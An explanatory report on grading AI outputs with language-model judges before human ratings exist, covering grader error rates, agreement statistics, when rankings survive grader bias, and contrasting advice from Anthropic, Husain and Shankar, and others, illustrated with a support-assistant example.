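# Grading AI outputs with a model before people have rated any: when it is sound and when it misleads

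## What it means to grade with a model before people have rated anything

An evaluation of an AI system gives it a set of inputs and scores its outputs. When the outputs were free text, people used to read and score them, because a correct answer can be worded in too many ways for string comparison to recognise them all. Language models now do much of this grading. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) reviewed 3,334 conference papers on text generation. Fewer than 1% of the papers from before 2023 used a language model to grade outputs. In 2025, 46% did, while 43% used human evaluation. Some teams have a model grade outputs that no person has rated yet, and plan to collect human ratings later. Until they have those ratings, nobody has measured how often the model's grades are wrong.

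### The parts of an evaluation

Suppose a subscription company has a support assistant on its website and is considering replacing the current version, A, with a new one, B. The company's evaluation team draws 1,000 past customer questions, such as "How do I cancel my subscription?", and collects an answer to each from both versions. Each question is a task and each answer is an output. The team then writes a rubric, which sets the criteria for scoring. Under this rubric, an answer is correct if it gives all the steps in the company's policy and invents no policy, phone number or link. Another language model, the grader, receives a question, an answer and the rubric, and returns a score, here either correct or incorrect. It marks 820 of A's answers correct and 850 of B's. The raw score is the share marked correct, which is 82% for A and 85% for B.

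The team wants to know the true rate, θ, which is the share of answers that the company's experienced support staff would call correct if they read them. One such person's verdict on one answer is a human rating, or label. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a set of guidelines for this kind of evaluation, borrows a distinction from the social sciences between a concept (here, a correct support answer), an indicator meant to measure it (the grader with its rubric) and a score. The measurement is valid if we can read the score as a statement about the concept, and the 82% figure doesn't show whether we can.

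Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines two more terms that are needed for assistants that act as well as talk. The transcript is the complete record of one attempt at a task, and the outcome is the state of the world after the attempt. An assistant can end a transcript with "Your subscription is cancelled" while the customer database still lists the subscription as active. Anthropic uses "grader" for any scoring logic, including code and people. In this report, the word means only a language model prompted to score another system's output, which many papers call an "LLM judge".

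### Unlabelled grading and its neighbours

Grading is unlabelled when no human has rated the outputs that the grader scores, so nobody can count the grader's errors. The support team, for example, has 2,000 verdicts and cannot tell how many its support staff would overturn. In the usual workflow, as Chehbouni and colleagues describe it, an evaluator picks the cases, sets the criteria, adjusts the grader's model and prompt, scores everything, and reports how well the scores correlate with some reference measure. Unlabelled grading has no human reference for that last step.

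When a model grades against a reference answer, it is given a trusted correct answer alongside the output and judges whether the two match. OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for a set of scoring tools, has a sample prompt that assigns 1 for an exact match with the reference, 0.5 for something similar in meaning, and 0 otherwise. A reference makes the grader's job much narrower, because without one it must determine the right answer itself. But a reference answer is not a rating of the output, so a team can have references for all 1,000 questions and still not know how often its grader misjudges whether an output matches.

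Code can replace a model as the grader when a program can check the result. In Anthropic's example of a refund request, a program checks whether the ticket was resolved and the refund processed, while a model grades the tone of the conversation. Programming tasks are usually checked with unit tests. Code grades the same output the same way every time, but those grades can be wrong. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, and Anthropic found that one of the causes was a check that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After the bugs were fixed and the model was given a less restrictive set-up, it scored 95%.

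Some graders have been checked against human labels. *SciIntBench* (2026) tests whether models keep to research-integrity norms. Three people independently labelled 1,000 of the responses that its graders had scored, 200 from each of five ways of framing the request. GPT-5.5 agreed with the human majority on 90.8% of the cases with a valid verdict, and Claude Opus 4.7 on 91.5%. Anyone using those scores knows roughly how often the graders err on that material under that rubric. If the support team used GPT-5.5 for its own questions, it would again be grading without human labels, because nobody has counted that model's errors on subscription policy.

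A model can also write the test questions or play the customer in a simulated conversation, which Anthropic describes as common practice for testing conversational agents. This changes the inputs, but it doesn't determine whether the grading is unlabelled. Support staff can rate answers to machine-written questions, and a model can grade answers to questions from real customers.

### One output at a time, or two side by side

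The support team's grader scores each answer alone. Papers call this pointwise or absolute scoring, and the score may be a verdict, as it is here, or a number on a scale such as 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, the grader gets a question with both answers and picks the better one or calls a tie. This produces a win rate. For example, B's answer might win on 430 questions and A's on 370, with 200 ties. A win rate doesn't show how good the answers are, since the better of two answers may still be wrong.

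Comparing two answers directly and scoring each one separately can give different results, even with the same grader and the same answers. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which of two chatbot answers a grader preferred, rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and repeated the grading. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases with direct comparison and about 9% with separate scoring. In another experiment, a program verified that both answers followed the formatting instructions equally well. Separate scores were identical for 85% to 93% of these pairs, depending on the grader, while direct comparison produced a tie for only 2% to 7%.

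Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, saw something similar on 29 tasks with 50 repeats of each judgement. The average gap between the two answers' scores was 0.19 points out of 10 for one grader and 0.36 for the other, with no significant difference overall, but both graders still picked winners when they compared the answers directly. Those answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so the scale had almost no room left to show a difference. A coarse scale will produce ties whether or not the answers are equally good, which is the main reason not to conclude from these results that separate scoring is more accurate. Both studies also used graders that are weak by current standards, and neither tested newer ones. Tripathi and colleagues used Llama 3.2 and 3.3 and Qwen2.5, and Yagubyan used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini.

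### Counting a grader's errors

Suppose support staff eventually rate all 1,000 of version A's answers. Their ratings might compare with the grader's verdicts like this.

| | Grader: correct | Grader: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Staff: correct** | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| **Staff: incorrect** | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| **Total** | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity (q1) is the share of outputs with a given property that the grader marks as having it. Here the property is being correct, so q1 = 760/800 = 0.95. Specificity (q0) is the share of outputs without the property that the grader marks as lacking it, which here is 140/200 = 0.70. The grader therefore rejects only 5% of correct answers but passes 30% of incorrect ones. The true rate (θ) is 80%, and the raw score is θq1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0) = 0.76 + 0.06 = 0.82, or 82%.

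Percentage agreement is the share of outputs on which the grader and staff give the same verdict, which here is (760 + 140)/1,000 = 90%. It makes a grader look better than it is when one verdict is much more common than the other. If 950 of the 1,000 answers were correct, a grader that marked everything correct would agree with the staff 95% of the time and would never catch a bad answer.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how far agreement exceeds what chance would give. With observed agreement p_o and chance agreement p_e, κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e). In the table, the staff call 80% of answers correct and the grader 82%. Two unrelated sets of verdicts with those frequencies would agree on 0.80 × 0.82 + 0.20 × 0.18 = 69.2% of answers, so κ = (0.900 − 0.692)/(1 − 0.692) = 0.68. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, as with the grader that marks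 everything correct.

The same percentage agreement can go with quite different kappas. GPT-5.5's 90.8% agreement on SciIntBench came with a kappa of 0.857, well above the 0.68 in the support example, because the verdicts were spread so that chance would have produced only about 36% agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical applications, cites a dataset with 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59 as an example of the effect of one dominant category. Those figures imply chance agreement of about 51%, roughly what two evenly split verdicts would give, so a dominant category isn't needed to explain them.

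*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues against using kappa to choose graders, mainly because kappa measures how consistently two raters label the same items, when the aim is accuracy against a known truth. Kappa also falls when one class is rare, even if the grader handles both classes well. A grader with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.95 has a kappa of 0.90 when half the answers are wrong and 0.41 when one in fifty is. The paper instead proposes balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.95 in both cases. For the support grader, it is 0.825. One class is often rare in safety evaluations, so *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports plain agreement alongside kappa. Reporting q1 and q0 seems better still, since they show which kind of mistake the grader makes.

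These formulas work on any two sets of verdicts, so the "agreement" a paper reports may be between two model graders. On SciIntBench, the two model graders agreed with each other on 96.3% of responses, more often than either agreed with people.

Rank correlation measures how closely the grader's ordering of several systems matches people's. Suppose the company has five versions of the assistant, and the grader's order differs from the staff's only in swapping the top two. Spearman's ρ, computed from the squared differences in rank, is then 0.90. Kendall's τ is computed from pairs of versions. Nine of the ten pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so τ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.80. Both coefficients run from −1 to 1 and ignore level, so a grader that gave every version ten points too many could still score a perfect 1. With only two versions, the order is either right or wrong, so each coefficient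 can only be 1 or −1.

### Four uses for the scores

The least demanding use of the grader's verdicts is choosing which answers to read. The grader marked 180 of A's answers incorrect. If the table above holds, 140 of those really are wrong, so a person reading them will find a bad answer more than three times in four, compared with one in five in a random sample. A false alarm takes a minute to read. But the grader also passed 60 bad answers, which the team will never find by reading only the flagged ones.

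But a stated level, such as "82% of answers are correct", is a claim about θ. Whether it is true depends on both error rates, and the team knows neither before anyone has rated an answer. If the company has promised its customers 80% or better, it needs to know this level.

The team can rank B above A even if the grader inflates both versions' scores equally, but the ranking is more sensitive to errors that favor one version. The gap is three points, and a slight bias toward B's style could produce all of it.

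Tracking means grading one system repeatedly as the company changes its prompts, documents or underlying model. Anthropic calls the strict form a regression evaluation, in which the assistant should pass nearly everything it used to pass and a falling score signals that something has broken. The score's absolute level matters little as long as the grader's errors stay consistent from month to month. A new grader model or an edited rubric changes those errors, and so can a shift in the assistant's answers towards the kind the grader misjudges.

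### How little set-up it takes

Chehbouni and colleagues write that model graders lower the barrier to evaluation "to an unprecedented degree", and the documentation of current tools supports this. *LLM Rubric*, a guide to one function of the widely used testing tool Promptfoo, shows that the whole grading instruction can be a single sentence, such as "Is not apologetic and provides a clear, concise answer". Promptfoo sends each output to a grader with that sentence and gets back a reason, a score between 0 and 1, and a pass or fail. If the user doesn't choose a grader, Promptfoo picks one based on which company's access key it finds, GPT-5 for OpenAI or Claude Sonnet 5 for Anthropic, so two colleagues running the same file may be using different graders.

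OpenAI has also scheduled that default, GPT-5, for shutdown on December 11, 2026. A team that uses it to chart its assistant's score will have to change graders, and a later jump in the chart may come from the new grader rather than the assistant. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the tool. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was acquiring Promptfoo, and it now directs users of its own evaluation service, which is due to close on November 30, 2026, to move to Promptfoo.

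Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK government's AI Security Institute, requires slightly more. UK AISI's *Model Grading* gives an example for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, in which the prompt template states the criterion and the dataset contains only questions. If the user names no grader, Inspect uses the model under evaluation. If the support team left that setting alone and A and B were built on different models, each version's model would grade its own answers. Inspect will stop with an error instead only if the user sets it to. Amazon's cloud service also supplies the rubric. AWS's *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5* contains ready-written grading prompts, including one for logical coherence on a five-point scale.

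None of these set-ups requires human ratings, though the guides recommend them. Promptfoo's *LLM as a Judge* tells users to test the grader on 30 to 50 human-labelled examples before trusting it to block a release, and Anthropic recommends that model graders be "closely calibrated with human experts". Yang and colleagues counted 679 papers from 2020 to 2025 that used a grader, and only 254 of them (37%) explicitly compared it with human judgement. Another 246 had no human evaluation. The remaining 179 used both people and a grader without reporting how the two compared, although three quarters of these had measured at least one criterion both ways. A language model classified the papers, and it matched human readers on 88.9% of a sample when the question was whether a paper compared the grader with human judgement.

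## The case for machine grades first and the case for human reading first

A model can grade all 2,000 of the support team's answers before the support staff have read the first few dozen. The argument for grading first is that the team can act on those scores now and leave the human ratings until later. It rests on five premises:

1. The rubric describes what people want from an answer.
2. The grader detects this better than chance, meaning that it passes good answers more often than bad ones (q1 > 1 − q0).
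3. The grader's errors fall alike on the systems that the team compares.
4. The decision at hand tolerates the error that remains.
5. Human ratings will follow, and they can correct what went wrong.

Others argue that a person should read some outputs before anyone writes a detailed rubric or builds a grader. They mostly doubt premise 1, because people often find out what they want only by reading outputs.

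### Which uses need which premises

| Use of the scores | 1. Rubric fits | 2. Better than chance | 3. Errors fall alike | 4. Error tolerable | 5. Ratings follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to read | Roughly | Yes | No | Usually true | No |
| Ranking versions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the decision | If a wrong choice is costly |
| Tracking one system | Yes | Yes | Yes, over time | Depends on the decision | From time to time |
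| Stating a level | Yes | Yes, but too weak | No help | Rarely true | Yes |

Choosing which outputs people read is the use of machine grades that needs the fewest assumptions, but the grader can steer people towards faults it can already detect. Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach a course on AI evaluation, make this point in *AI Evals* and advise including some randomly chosen outputs in every batch.

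Reporting a score as an absolute level has the strictest requirements. The support grader (q1 = 0.95, q0 = 0.70) easily beats chance, yet its raw score is two points too high. Premise 3 doesn't help because there is no second score to compare against, so the errors can't cancel. The team needs either some human ratings or a decision that tolerates a wide margin of error.

### What more grading can fix

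Random error comes from which questions the team drew and from any inconsistency in the grader between runs. It averages out as the team grades more answers. Systematic error remains however many answers the team grades. The support grader's systematic error is two points, because it wrongly passes more answers than it wrongly rejects.

Suppose the true rate is 80% and the grader has the error rates above. For n answers, the raw score then has a standard deviation of √(0.82 × 0.18/n), and 95% of scores fall within about two standard deviations of 82%.

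| | 100 answers | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of random error | ±7.5 points | ±0.75 points |
| Systematic error | +2 points | +2 points |
| Usual range of the raw score | 74.5% to 89.5% | 81.2% to 82.8% |
| Human ratings that would be as accurate | 85 | 386 |

With 100 answers, the range is wide enough to include the true rate. Grading 10,000 answers makes the range ten times narrower, so it no longer includes the true rate. A team that reports the narrower range without mentioning the grader's errors will be more confident in a wrong estimate.

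The last row shows how many randomly sampled human ratings would have the same typical total error as the machine grades, assuming the staff's verdict defines a correct answer and human ratings therefore have no systematic error. Going from 100 to 10,000 machine grades raises this number from 85 to 386, and adding more could never raise it above 400. If the systematic error were ten points instead of two, the limit would be 16. Without labels, the team can't know which of these situations it is in.

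Grading more answers helps more with rankings, provided premise 3 holds. The gap between A's 82% and B's 85% has a margin of error of about ±10 points with 100 answers per version and about ±1 point with 10,000, so only the larger sample can show that B is ahead. But if the gap comes from a bias towards B, 10,000 answers will make it look as certain as a real difference would.

In *Successful language model evals*, the AI researcher Jason Wei suggests using at least 1,000 examples, because smaller tests are noisy, and warns that people stop trusting a test with many mistakes in it. He stopped using Natural Questions, a question-answering test, once GPT-4 (a model from 2023) was good enough that most answers marked wrong were due to mistakes in the test's answer key, not the model's answers. The same number of grading mistakes does more damage as a system improves, because they make up a larger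 share of the answers marked wrong.

### Anthropic's advice

Anthropic's current developer guide, *Define success criteria and build evaluations*, tells developers to "prioritize volume over quality". It recommends many questions with "slightly lower signal automated grading" over fewer that people grade by hand. It describes human grading as flexible and high in quality but slow and expensive, and adds "Avoid if possible". It tells developers to test that a model grader is reliable before scaling up. This advice is at least a couple of model generations old. The current guide has sample code for Claude Opus 5.5, while an earlier version with the same advice, *Create strong empirical evaluations*, has sample code for a Claude 3.5 Sonnet release from October 2024.

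The word "slightly" matters a lot here. Thousands of machine grades are more useful than 300 human ratings if the grader's systematic error is two points, but less useful than the few ratings an expert could produce in an afternoon if the error is ten points. The reliability test is supposed to show how large the error is, although the guide doesn't explain how to run one. Read strictly, the guide doesn't recommend acting on an untested grader.

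Some of its examples also start from human labels, such as 1,000 tweets whose sentiment people have already classified. Others don't, including one in which a grader rates replies to 100 customer inquiries from 1 to 5 for a tone such as empathy, with no reference answer. According to a comment in that code, it is generally best to grade with a different model from the one that wrote the replies, but the code uses Claude Opus 5.5 for both. If a developer copied it to compare Opus 5.5 with another company's model, premise 3 might not hold, because a grader may favour its own model's outputs.

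Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from January 2026, gives people a larger role. It recommends calibrating graders closely with experts. It also recommends that teams read the transcripts and grades from many attempts, because otherwise they won't know whether their graders work. Anthropic's own staff don't take a score at face value until someone has looked into the evaluation and read some transcripts. Once a grading system is robust, occasional human review is enough. The article suggests reading a sample of transcripts every week and reserving large, structured human studies for calibrating graders and judging subjective outputs.

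It also requires far fewer tasks at the start. Anthropic finds that teams put off building evaluations because they think they need hundreds of tasks, when 20 to 50 drawn from real failures would be enough, since early changes to a system tend to have large effects. That few tasks will suffice only if the effects really are large. If two versions each pass a little over 80% of tasks and their results are independent, the margin of error on the difference in their pass rates is about ±15 percentage points with 50 tasks and ±23 with 20.

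Andrew Ng, the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, would start with even less. In *We Iterate on Models. We Can Iterate on Evals, Too*, Ng (2025) suggests beginning with as few as five examples and an unpolished metric, then improving the evaluation alongside the system. He complains that teams automate too late and keep judging dozens of outputs by hand after every update. In a good evaluation, he says, A should score much higher than B if a skilled human judge finds it much better, and the scores should be about equal if the judge finds the two about equal. Applying that standard takes a human judge, and Ng presents early automated scores as a complement to manual evaluation. He also thinks relying purely on human judgement is a great way to start a project.

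### Husain and Shankar's advice

Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Building eval systems that improve your AI product*, begin by having one expert review about 100 user interactions. For a product that analyses legal documents, the expert might be a lawyer. The expert marks each interaction as a pass or fail for the AI and writes a free-form critique, then groups the critiques into fewer than ten kinds of failure and counts how often each occurs. The team builds automated checks only after this, using code where a rule is enough and a model grader where judgement is needed. The team compares the model grader's verdicts with the expert's before relying on it.

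*AI Evals* currently advises that a person annotate at least 30 transcripts alone before an AI agent suggests any failures. The agent may pick a varied sample for the person to annotate. Afterward, it searches the remaining transcripts for similar failures, and the person accepts or rejects each suggestion. The person goes first because an agent's early guesses can bias them, and they may then miss failures that only someone who knows the product would notice.

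Their main objection to grading first is that nobody can predict how a language model will fail. Asked whether teams should write evaluations before building a feature, they answer "Generally no" and advise writing them for "errors you discover, not errors you imagine". They make an exception for constraints known in advance, such as never mentioning a competitor. They also think ready-made scores for qualities like helpfulness or coherence create false confidence, though they accept using such scores to find transcripts worth reading.

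According to The Pragmatic Engineer, NurtureBoss, which makes an assistant for apartment leasing, began its new workflow with a systematic review of its conversation transcripts. The most common problems were awkward conversation flow, failures to hand the customer over to a person, and trouble with rescheduling. In one conversation, the assistant offered a virtual tour that the company didn't provide. A generic helpfulness score could have been high despite these problems.

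A model that does the reading can also hide a problem by putting it in the wrong category. *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025), on Husain's site, gives the example of users who keep complaining of "lag". The model puts the complaints under general performance issues, so the team never learns that slow responses are a recurring problem.

### How each side can answer the other

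Advocates of machine grading first can argue that a small sample read by people can miss rare failures. If 1% of answers have a serious fault, a person who reads 100 random answers has a 37% chance of seeing none of them. Suppose the rubric covers that fault, and the support grader catches 70% of the faulty answers and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 answers, it will flag 565, of which 70 are faulty. Most of the flags are false alarms, but about one in eight flagged answers is faulty, compared with one in a hundred answers picked at random.

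They can also say that writing an evaluation early is useful in itself. Anthropic observes that two engineers can read the same specification and form different ideas of how the AI should handle unusual cases, and that writing the tests resolves the difference. Machine grades can also help the expert. Husain's *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* (2024) describes a project at the software company Honeycomb in which the expert, Phillip Carter, compared his verdicts on database queries with a grader's. After three revisions of the grader's prompt, their verdicts matched more than 90% of the time on a set in which about half the queries were bad. Reading the grader's reasoning also made Carter realise that he had judged some edge cases inconsistently. But he had already supplied his own verdicts and critiques, so this doesn't show that machine grading should come first.

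In reply, Husain and Shankar can say that Anthropic's "slow and expensive" applies to having people grade everything, which they don't propose. Their minimum is half an hour spent on 20 to 50 outputs after each significant change. The full process takes longer, and they report spending 60% to 80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation in their own projects. But reading the first 30 transcripts takes little time, and it tests premise 1. If the rubric leaves out the fault that annoys customers most, grading 10,000 outputs won't reveal it. The order also matters because a team that reads first can always run the grader afterwards, but a reader who has seen the machine's grades can't go back to reading without them.

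The disagreement between the two sides is easy to overstate, since both want people to read transcripts regularly and to check model graders against experts. They disagree most clearly about writing evaluations for a feature that doesn't exist yet, which Anthropic recommends and Husain and Shankar mostly advise against. Both argue from experience with products and clients, and *AI Evals* opens by calling its contents "sharp opinions about what works in most cases". Both also have a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells models that do the grading and Husain and Shankar sell a course that teaches the reading. Reading before the first large grading run seems hard to argue against when it takes only half an hour.

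### Choosing a prompt draft

Whether the remaining error is tolerable (premise 4) depends on what the team will do with the scores. Suppose the support team has two drafts of the assistant's prompt and wants to develop one further. The drafts produce good answers 78% and 82% of the time. The grader has the same error rates on both, and it passes 30% of bad answers. If it grades 1,000 answers from each draft, it will score the better draft higher about 93% of the time. Support staff who rated 100 answers from each would do so about 76% of the time. The grader picks the better draft more often, despite its errors, because it grades ten times as many answers.

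The result depends on premise 3. The grader shrinks the true gap of four points to 2.6, so a bias of 2.6 points towards the weaker draft would make the team equally likely to choose either draft. With a larger bias, more grading would make the wrong choice more likely. But the wrong choice would leave the team with a draft four points worse that no customer has seen and that the team is about to revise anyway, so the team can reasonably choose without human ratings.

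That tolerance applies only to a single choice. If the team picks the top-scoring option in ten rounds running, it selects each time for whatever the grader wrongly rewards, and the errors can add up. Husain and Shankar warn in *AI Evals* that automated prompt optimisers can reduce known failures but can't discover new ones, and a person who always follows the scores has the same problem. Reading a few dozen of the winner's answers every few rounds would be a quick safeguard.

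### Clearing a medical assistant for release

Suppose a company will release a medical assistant only if at most one answer in 1,000 is harmful. Anthropic's developer guide gives a similar example target for toxicity, with a content filter flagging fewer than 0.1% of 10,000 outputs. Such a target limits the number of flags, which may differ from the number of bad outputs. If the model grading the medical answers wrongly flagged 0.1% of safe ones, it would produce about ten false alarms in 10,000 answers, and the assistant would reach the limit without giving any harmful advice.

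Husain and Shankar give medical advice as an example of a product where missing a harmful suggestion is far worse than raising a false alarm. Suppose the limit is ten harmful answers in 10,000, and the grader flags nine, all of them harmful. If it catches 90% of harmful answers, there are ten in total and the assistant just meets the limit. If it catches 10%, there are 90, which is nine times the limit. The raw score is 0.09% in both cases. Grading a million answers wouldn't show which case is true, because the grader would flag about 900 in either. Reading the flagged answers wouldn't show it either, because the harmful answers it missed are among those it passed.

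Reading 100 transcripts first doesn't show that the assistant meets the 0.1% limit either. If a doctor finds nothing harmful in 100 random answers, that rules out rates above about 3%, thirty times the limit, with 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 0.1% by human reading alone would take about 3,000 random answers with none harmful. Anthropic notes that studies in complex domains such as healthcare need human experts, so experts would have to rate all 3,000.

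So premise 4 fails for this decision, and the company has to rely on premise 5. That works only if the ratings come before the release. Ratings collected afterwards could correct the reported rate of harmful answers, but patients would already have acted on some of those answers.

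## What unlabelled scores can and cannot determine

The support team's raw score was 82% and the true rate was 80%. The grader's error rates account for the whole difference. Without labels, the team doesn't know those error rates, but it can still use the arithmetic that links them to the score to work out which conclusions are safe. Except where noted, this section assumes the team has graded enough answers to make random error negligible.

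### From the true rate to the raw score

The raw score has two parts: the correct answers that the grader recognises, θq1, and the wrong answers that it passes, (1 − θ)(1 − q0). Adding them and collecting the terms in θ gives:

expected raw score = (q0 + q1 − 1)θ + (1 − q0)

A system that is never correct scores 1 − q0, the share of bad answers that the grader passes. The score rises in a straight line with the true rate of correct answers, up to q1 for a system that is always correct. The support grader (q1 = 0.95, q0 = 0.70) can only give scores between 30% and 95%, and each extra point in the true rate adds 0.65 points to the score.

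Because the grader's scale is compressed at both ends, it scores weak systems too high and strong ones too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the error changes direction at a true rate of (1 − q0)/(2 − q0 − q1), which is about 86% for the support grader. A version that was right 95% of the time would score only 92%, so the team can't correct for leniency by subtracting two points from every score.

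Lee and colleagues also simulated tests of 1,000 answers with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7, and put the usual 95% confidence interval around each raw score. At all but a few true rates, the interval almost never contained the true rate.

### One score, three unknowns

Suppose a grader marks 66% of a system's answers correct. If the grader is perfect, the true rate is 66%. If it marks 90% of correct answers correct (q1 = 0.9) and 70% of incorrect answers incorrect (q0 = 0.7), the true rate is 60%, because 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66. If q1 = 0.95 and q0 = 0.5, the true rate is about 36%. The team has observed only the 66% and doesn't know the true rate, q1 or q0, so it can't tell from the data which of these true rates is right.

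Even if the grader beats chance, the true rate could be anything from 0% to 100% when the score is 66%. A system with no correct answers would score 66% if the grader passed 66% of bad answers, and a system with only correct answers would score 66% if the grader passed 66% of good ones. The grader could beat chance in both cases.

Real graders give very different scores to the same outputs. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked feedback that Qwen Coder Plus had written on students' Python programs. The most critical grader judged 75.2% of the feedback valid and the most lenient judged 97.6% valid, while human experts judged 92.8% valid. All the graders date from 2025 or earlier.

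Grading more systems doesn't solve the problem, because each new score adds another unknown true rate. Adding graders doesn't solve it either, even if every grader treats all systems alike. Jain and colleagues had 14 graders score 14 systems, which gave them 196 scores and only 42 unknowns: 14 true rates and two error rates per grader. Those scores still don't determine the true rates, because one can shift or stretch the whole set of true rates, adjust each grader's error rates to match, and get the same 196 scores, as long as every rate stays between 0 and 1. Jain and colleagues needed human ratings of some systems' outputs to fix the scale. A team could also look at which graders agree on which individual answers, but to learn anything from that, it must assume something about how often graders make the same mistakes.

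### When the order survives

Ranking two versions requires less information than estimating their true rates. Suppose the grader passes a share q1 of good outputs and fails a share q0 of bad ones. If these shares are the same for both versions and q0 + q1 is above 1, the version with the higher true rate gets the higher score. With q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7, true rates of 60% and 70% appear as scores of 66% and 72%, so the order is right but the gap shrinks from ten points to six.

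A team that sees only the scores of 66% and 72% can't recover the true rates, but their order is the same for each of the three graders described above.

| Grader | True rate behind 66% | True rate behind 72% | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 66% | 72% | 6 points |
| q1 = 0.9, q0 = 0.7 | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| q1 = 0.95, q0 = 0.5 | 36% | 49% | 13 points |

The true gap is also never smaller than the raw gap, because q0 + q1 − 1 is at most 1. So the team can say the second version is better by at least six points without knowing whether either version is good.

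Detecting the shrunken six-point gap, however, takes about 2.6 times as many answers as detecting the original ten-point gap with perfect grades. If q0 + q1 equals 1, the line is flat and every system gets the same score. If their sum is below 1, the line slopes down and the ranking is reversed.

Tracking an assistant from month to month works the same way as comparing versions. If the grader's error rates stayed constant and the assistant's score rose by two points in March and four in April, the true improvement was twice as large in April.

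Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove in *LLMs Judging LLMs* that the order of the systems can be recovered from pass-or-fail grades if error rates are equal and grading is better than chance. They also show that when graders treat their own outputs differently, the order can still be recovered with at least two graders and four systems, as long as each grader treats all the other systems alike.

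They prove that this fails for scales with three or more levels. Suppose a grader scores answers from 1 to 3. It gives 40% of A's answers a 1 and 60% a 2, an average of 1.6. It gives 55% of B's answers a 1 and 45% a 3, an average of 1.9. If the grader is perfect, B is better. But suppose it has one fault, which is that it gives a 1 to 40% of the answers that deserve a 2. Then all of A's answers may have deserved a 2, which would make A's true average 2.0. B had no answers that deserved a 2, so its average is still 1.9, and A is better. The grader applies the same standard to both versions, but its fault lowers only A's scores.

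This is a good reason to use pass-or-fail grades for a ranking without labels, though a ranking on a longer scale isn't necessarily wrong. Vossler and colleagues varied their assumptions about grader quality on five datasets. The rankings held up on some, including GPQA (hard science questions) and SummEval (summaries), but not on Omni-MATH (competition mathematics).

### How unequal errors reverse the order

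Now suppose the grader misses more mistakes in B's answers than in A's, perhaps because B sounds more confident. A has a true rate of 70%, and the grader has q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.8 on A's answers. B has a true rate of 62%, and the grader has q1 = 0.95 and q0 = 0.6 on B's answers.

| Out of 1,000 answers | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 700 | 620 |
| Correct answers that the grader passes | 630 | 589 |
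| Wrong answers | 300 | 380 |
| Wrong answers that the grader passes | 60 | 152 |
| Raw score | 69% | 74% |

B looks five points better and is really eight points worse.

This grader agrees with people on 87% of A's answers and 82% of B's. A grader with q1 and q0 both at 0.6 on both versions would be right only 60% of the time, but it would rank the two versions correctly given enough answers. A grader's accuracy on individual answers is therefore a poor guide to whether its rankings are right. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites two earlier papers that reached similar conclusions. Dorner and colleagues (2025) showed that a grader's bias can disturb rankings even when its accuracy is high. Gera and colleagues (2025) compared 48 grader set-ups and found that the quality of verdicts and rankings can diverge.

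Much smaller differences could produce the support team's three-point gap between A and B. If both versions had a true rate of 80%, B would still score three points higher if the grader rejected one in 80 of its good answers instead of one in 20, or if it passed 45% of B's bad answers instead of 30%.

The error rates don't have to be exactly equal, though. When the true rates are near 80%, a one-point difference in sensitivity changes the score by 0.8 points, and a one-point difference in specificity changes it by 0.2. If the team had good reason to think the sensitivities differed by at most one point and the specificities by at most five, the grader's bias could explain at most 1.8 points of the gap, and B would really be ahead.

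There are reasons to expect graders to misjudge some models more than others. For example, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that graders overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a grader accepts a wrong answer when it would have made the same mistake.

Lee and colleagues tested whether raw grades preserve a ranking. They used votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two anonymous models' answers, to rank six models from 2023. They also ranked the models by each grader's choices on 100 random subsets of the same comparisons. GPT-4.1 reproduced the full human order in 86% of the subsets, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 7% and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

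This result is less bad than it sounds, because Gemini 3 Flash's average Kendall's τ was 0.867, which is equivalent to reversing one pair out of 15. Each subset also contained 90% of the same data, so this was closer to one mistake repeated 100 times than to 100 separate failures. The test included none of today's strongest models as graders.

### Rare behaviours

Suppose the team wants to know how often its assistant promises a refund that the company's policy doesn't allow. This happens in 1% of transcripts, and the grader is right 95% of the time whether or not a transcript contains such a promise. Out of 10,000 transcripts, 100 contain one, and the grader flags 95 of them. It also wrongly flags 495 of the other 9,900. The raw score is 5.9%, almost six times the true rate, and only 16% of the flagged transcripts are real cases.

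Even if a grader is right 95% of the time, fewer than 95% of its flags may be real, because that share also depends on how common real problems are. In *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020), the economist Jörg Stoye notes that people who confuse a medical test's error rate with the share of its results that are wrong are neglecting the base rate, meaning how common the condition is.

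When θ is close to zero, the raw score is close to 1 − q0, so it mostly measures the grader's false alarms. If the team eliminated the false promises, the score would fall only from 5.9% to 5.0%. If their rate doubled to 2%, the score would rise to 6.8%. But a one-point drop in the grader's specificity would raise the score to 6.9% even if the assistant stayed the same.

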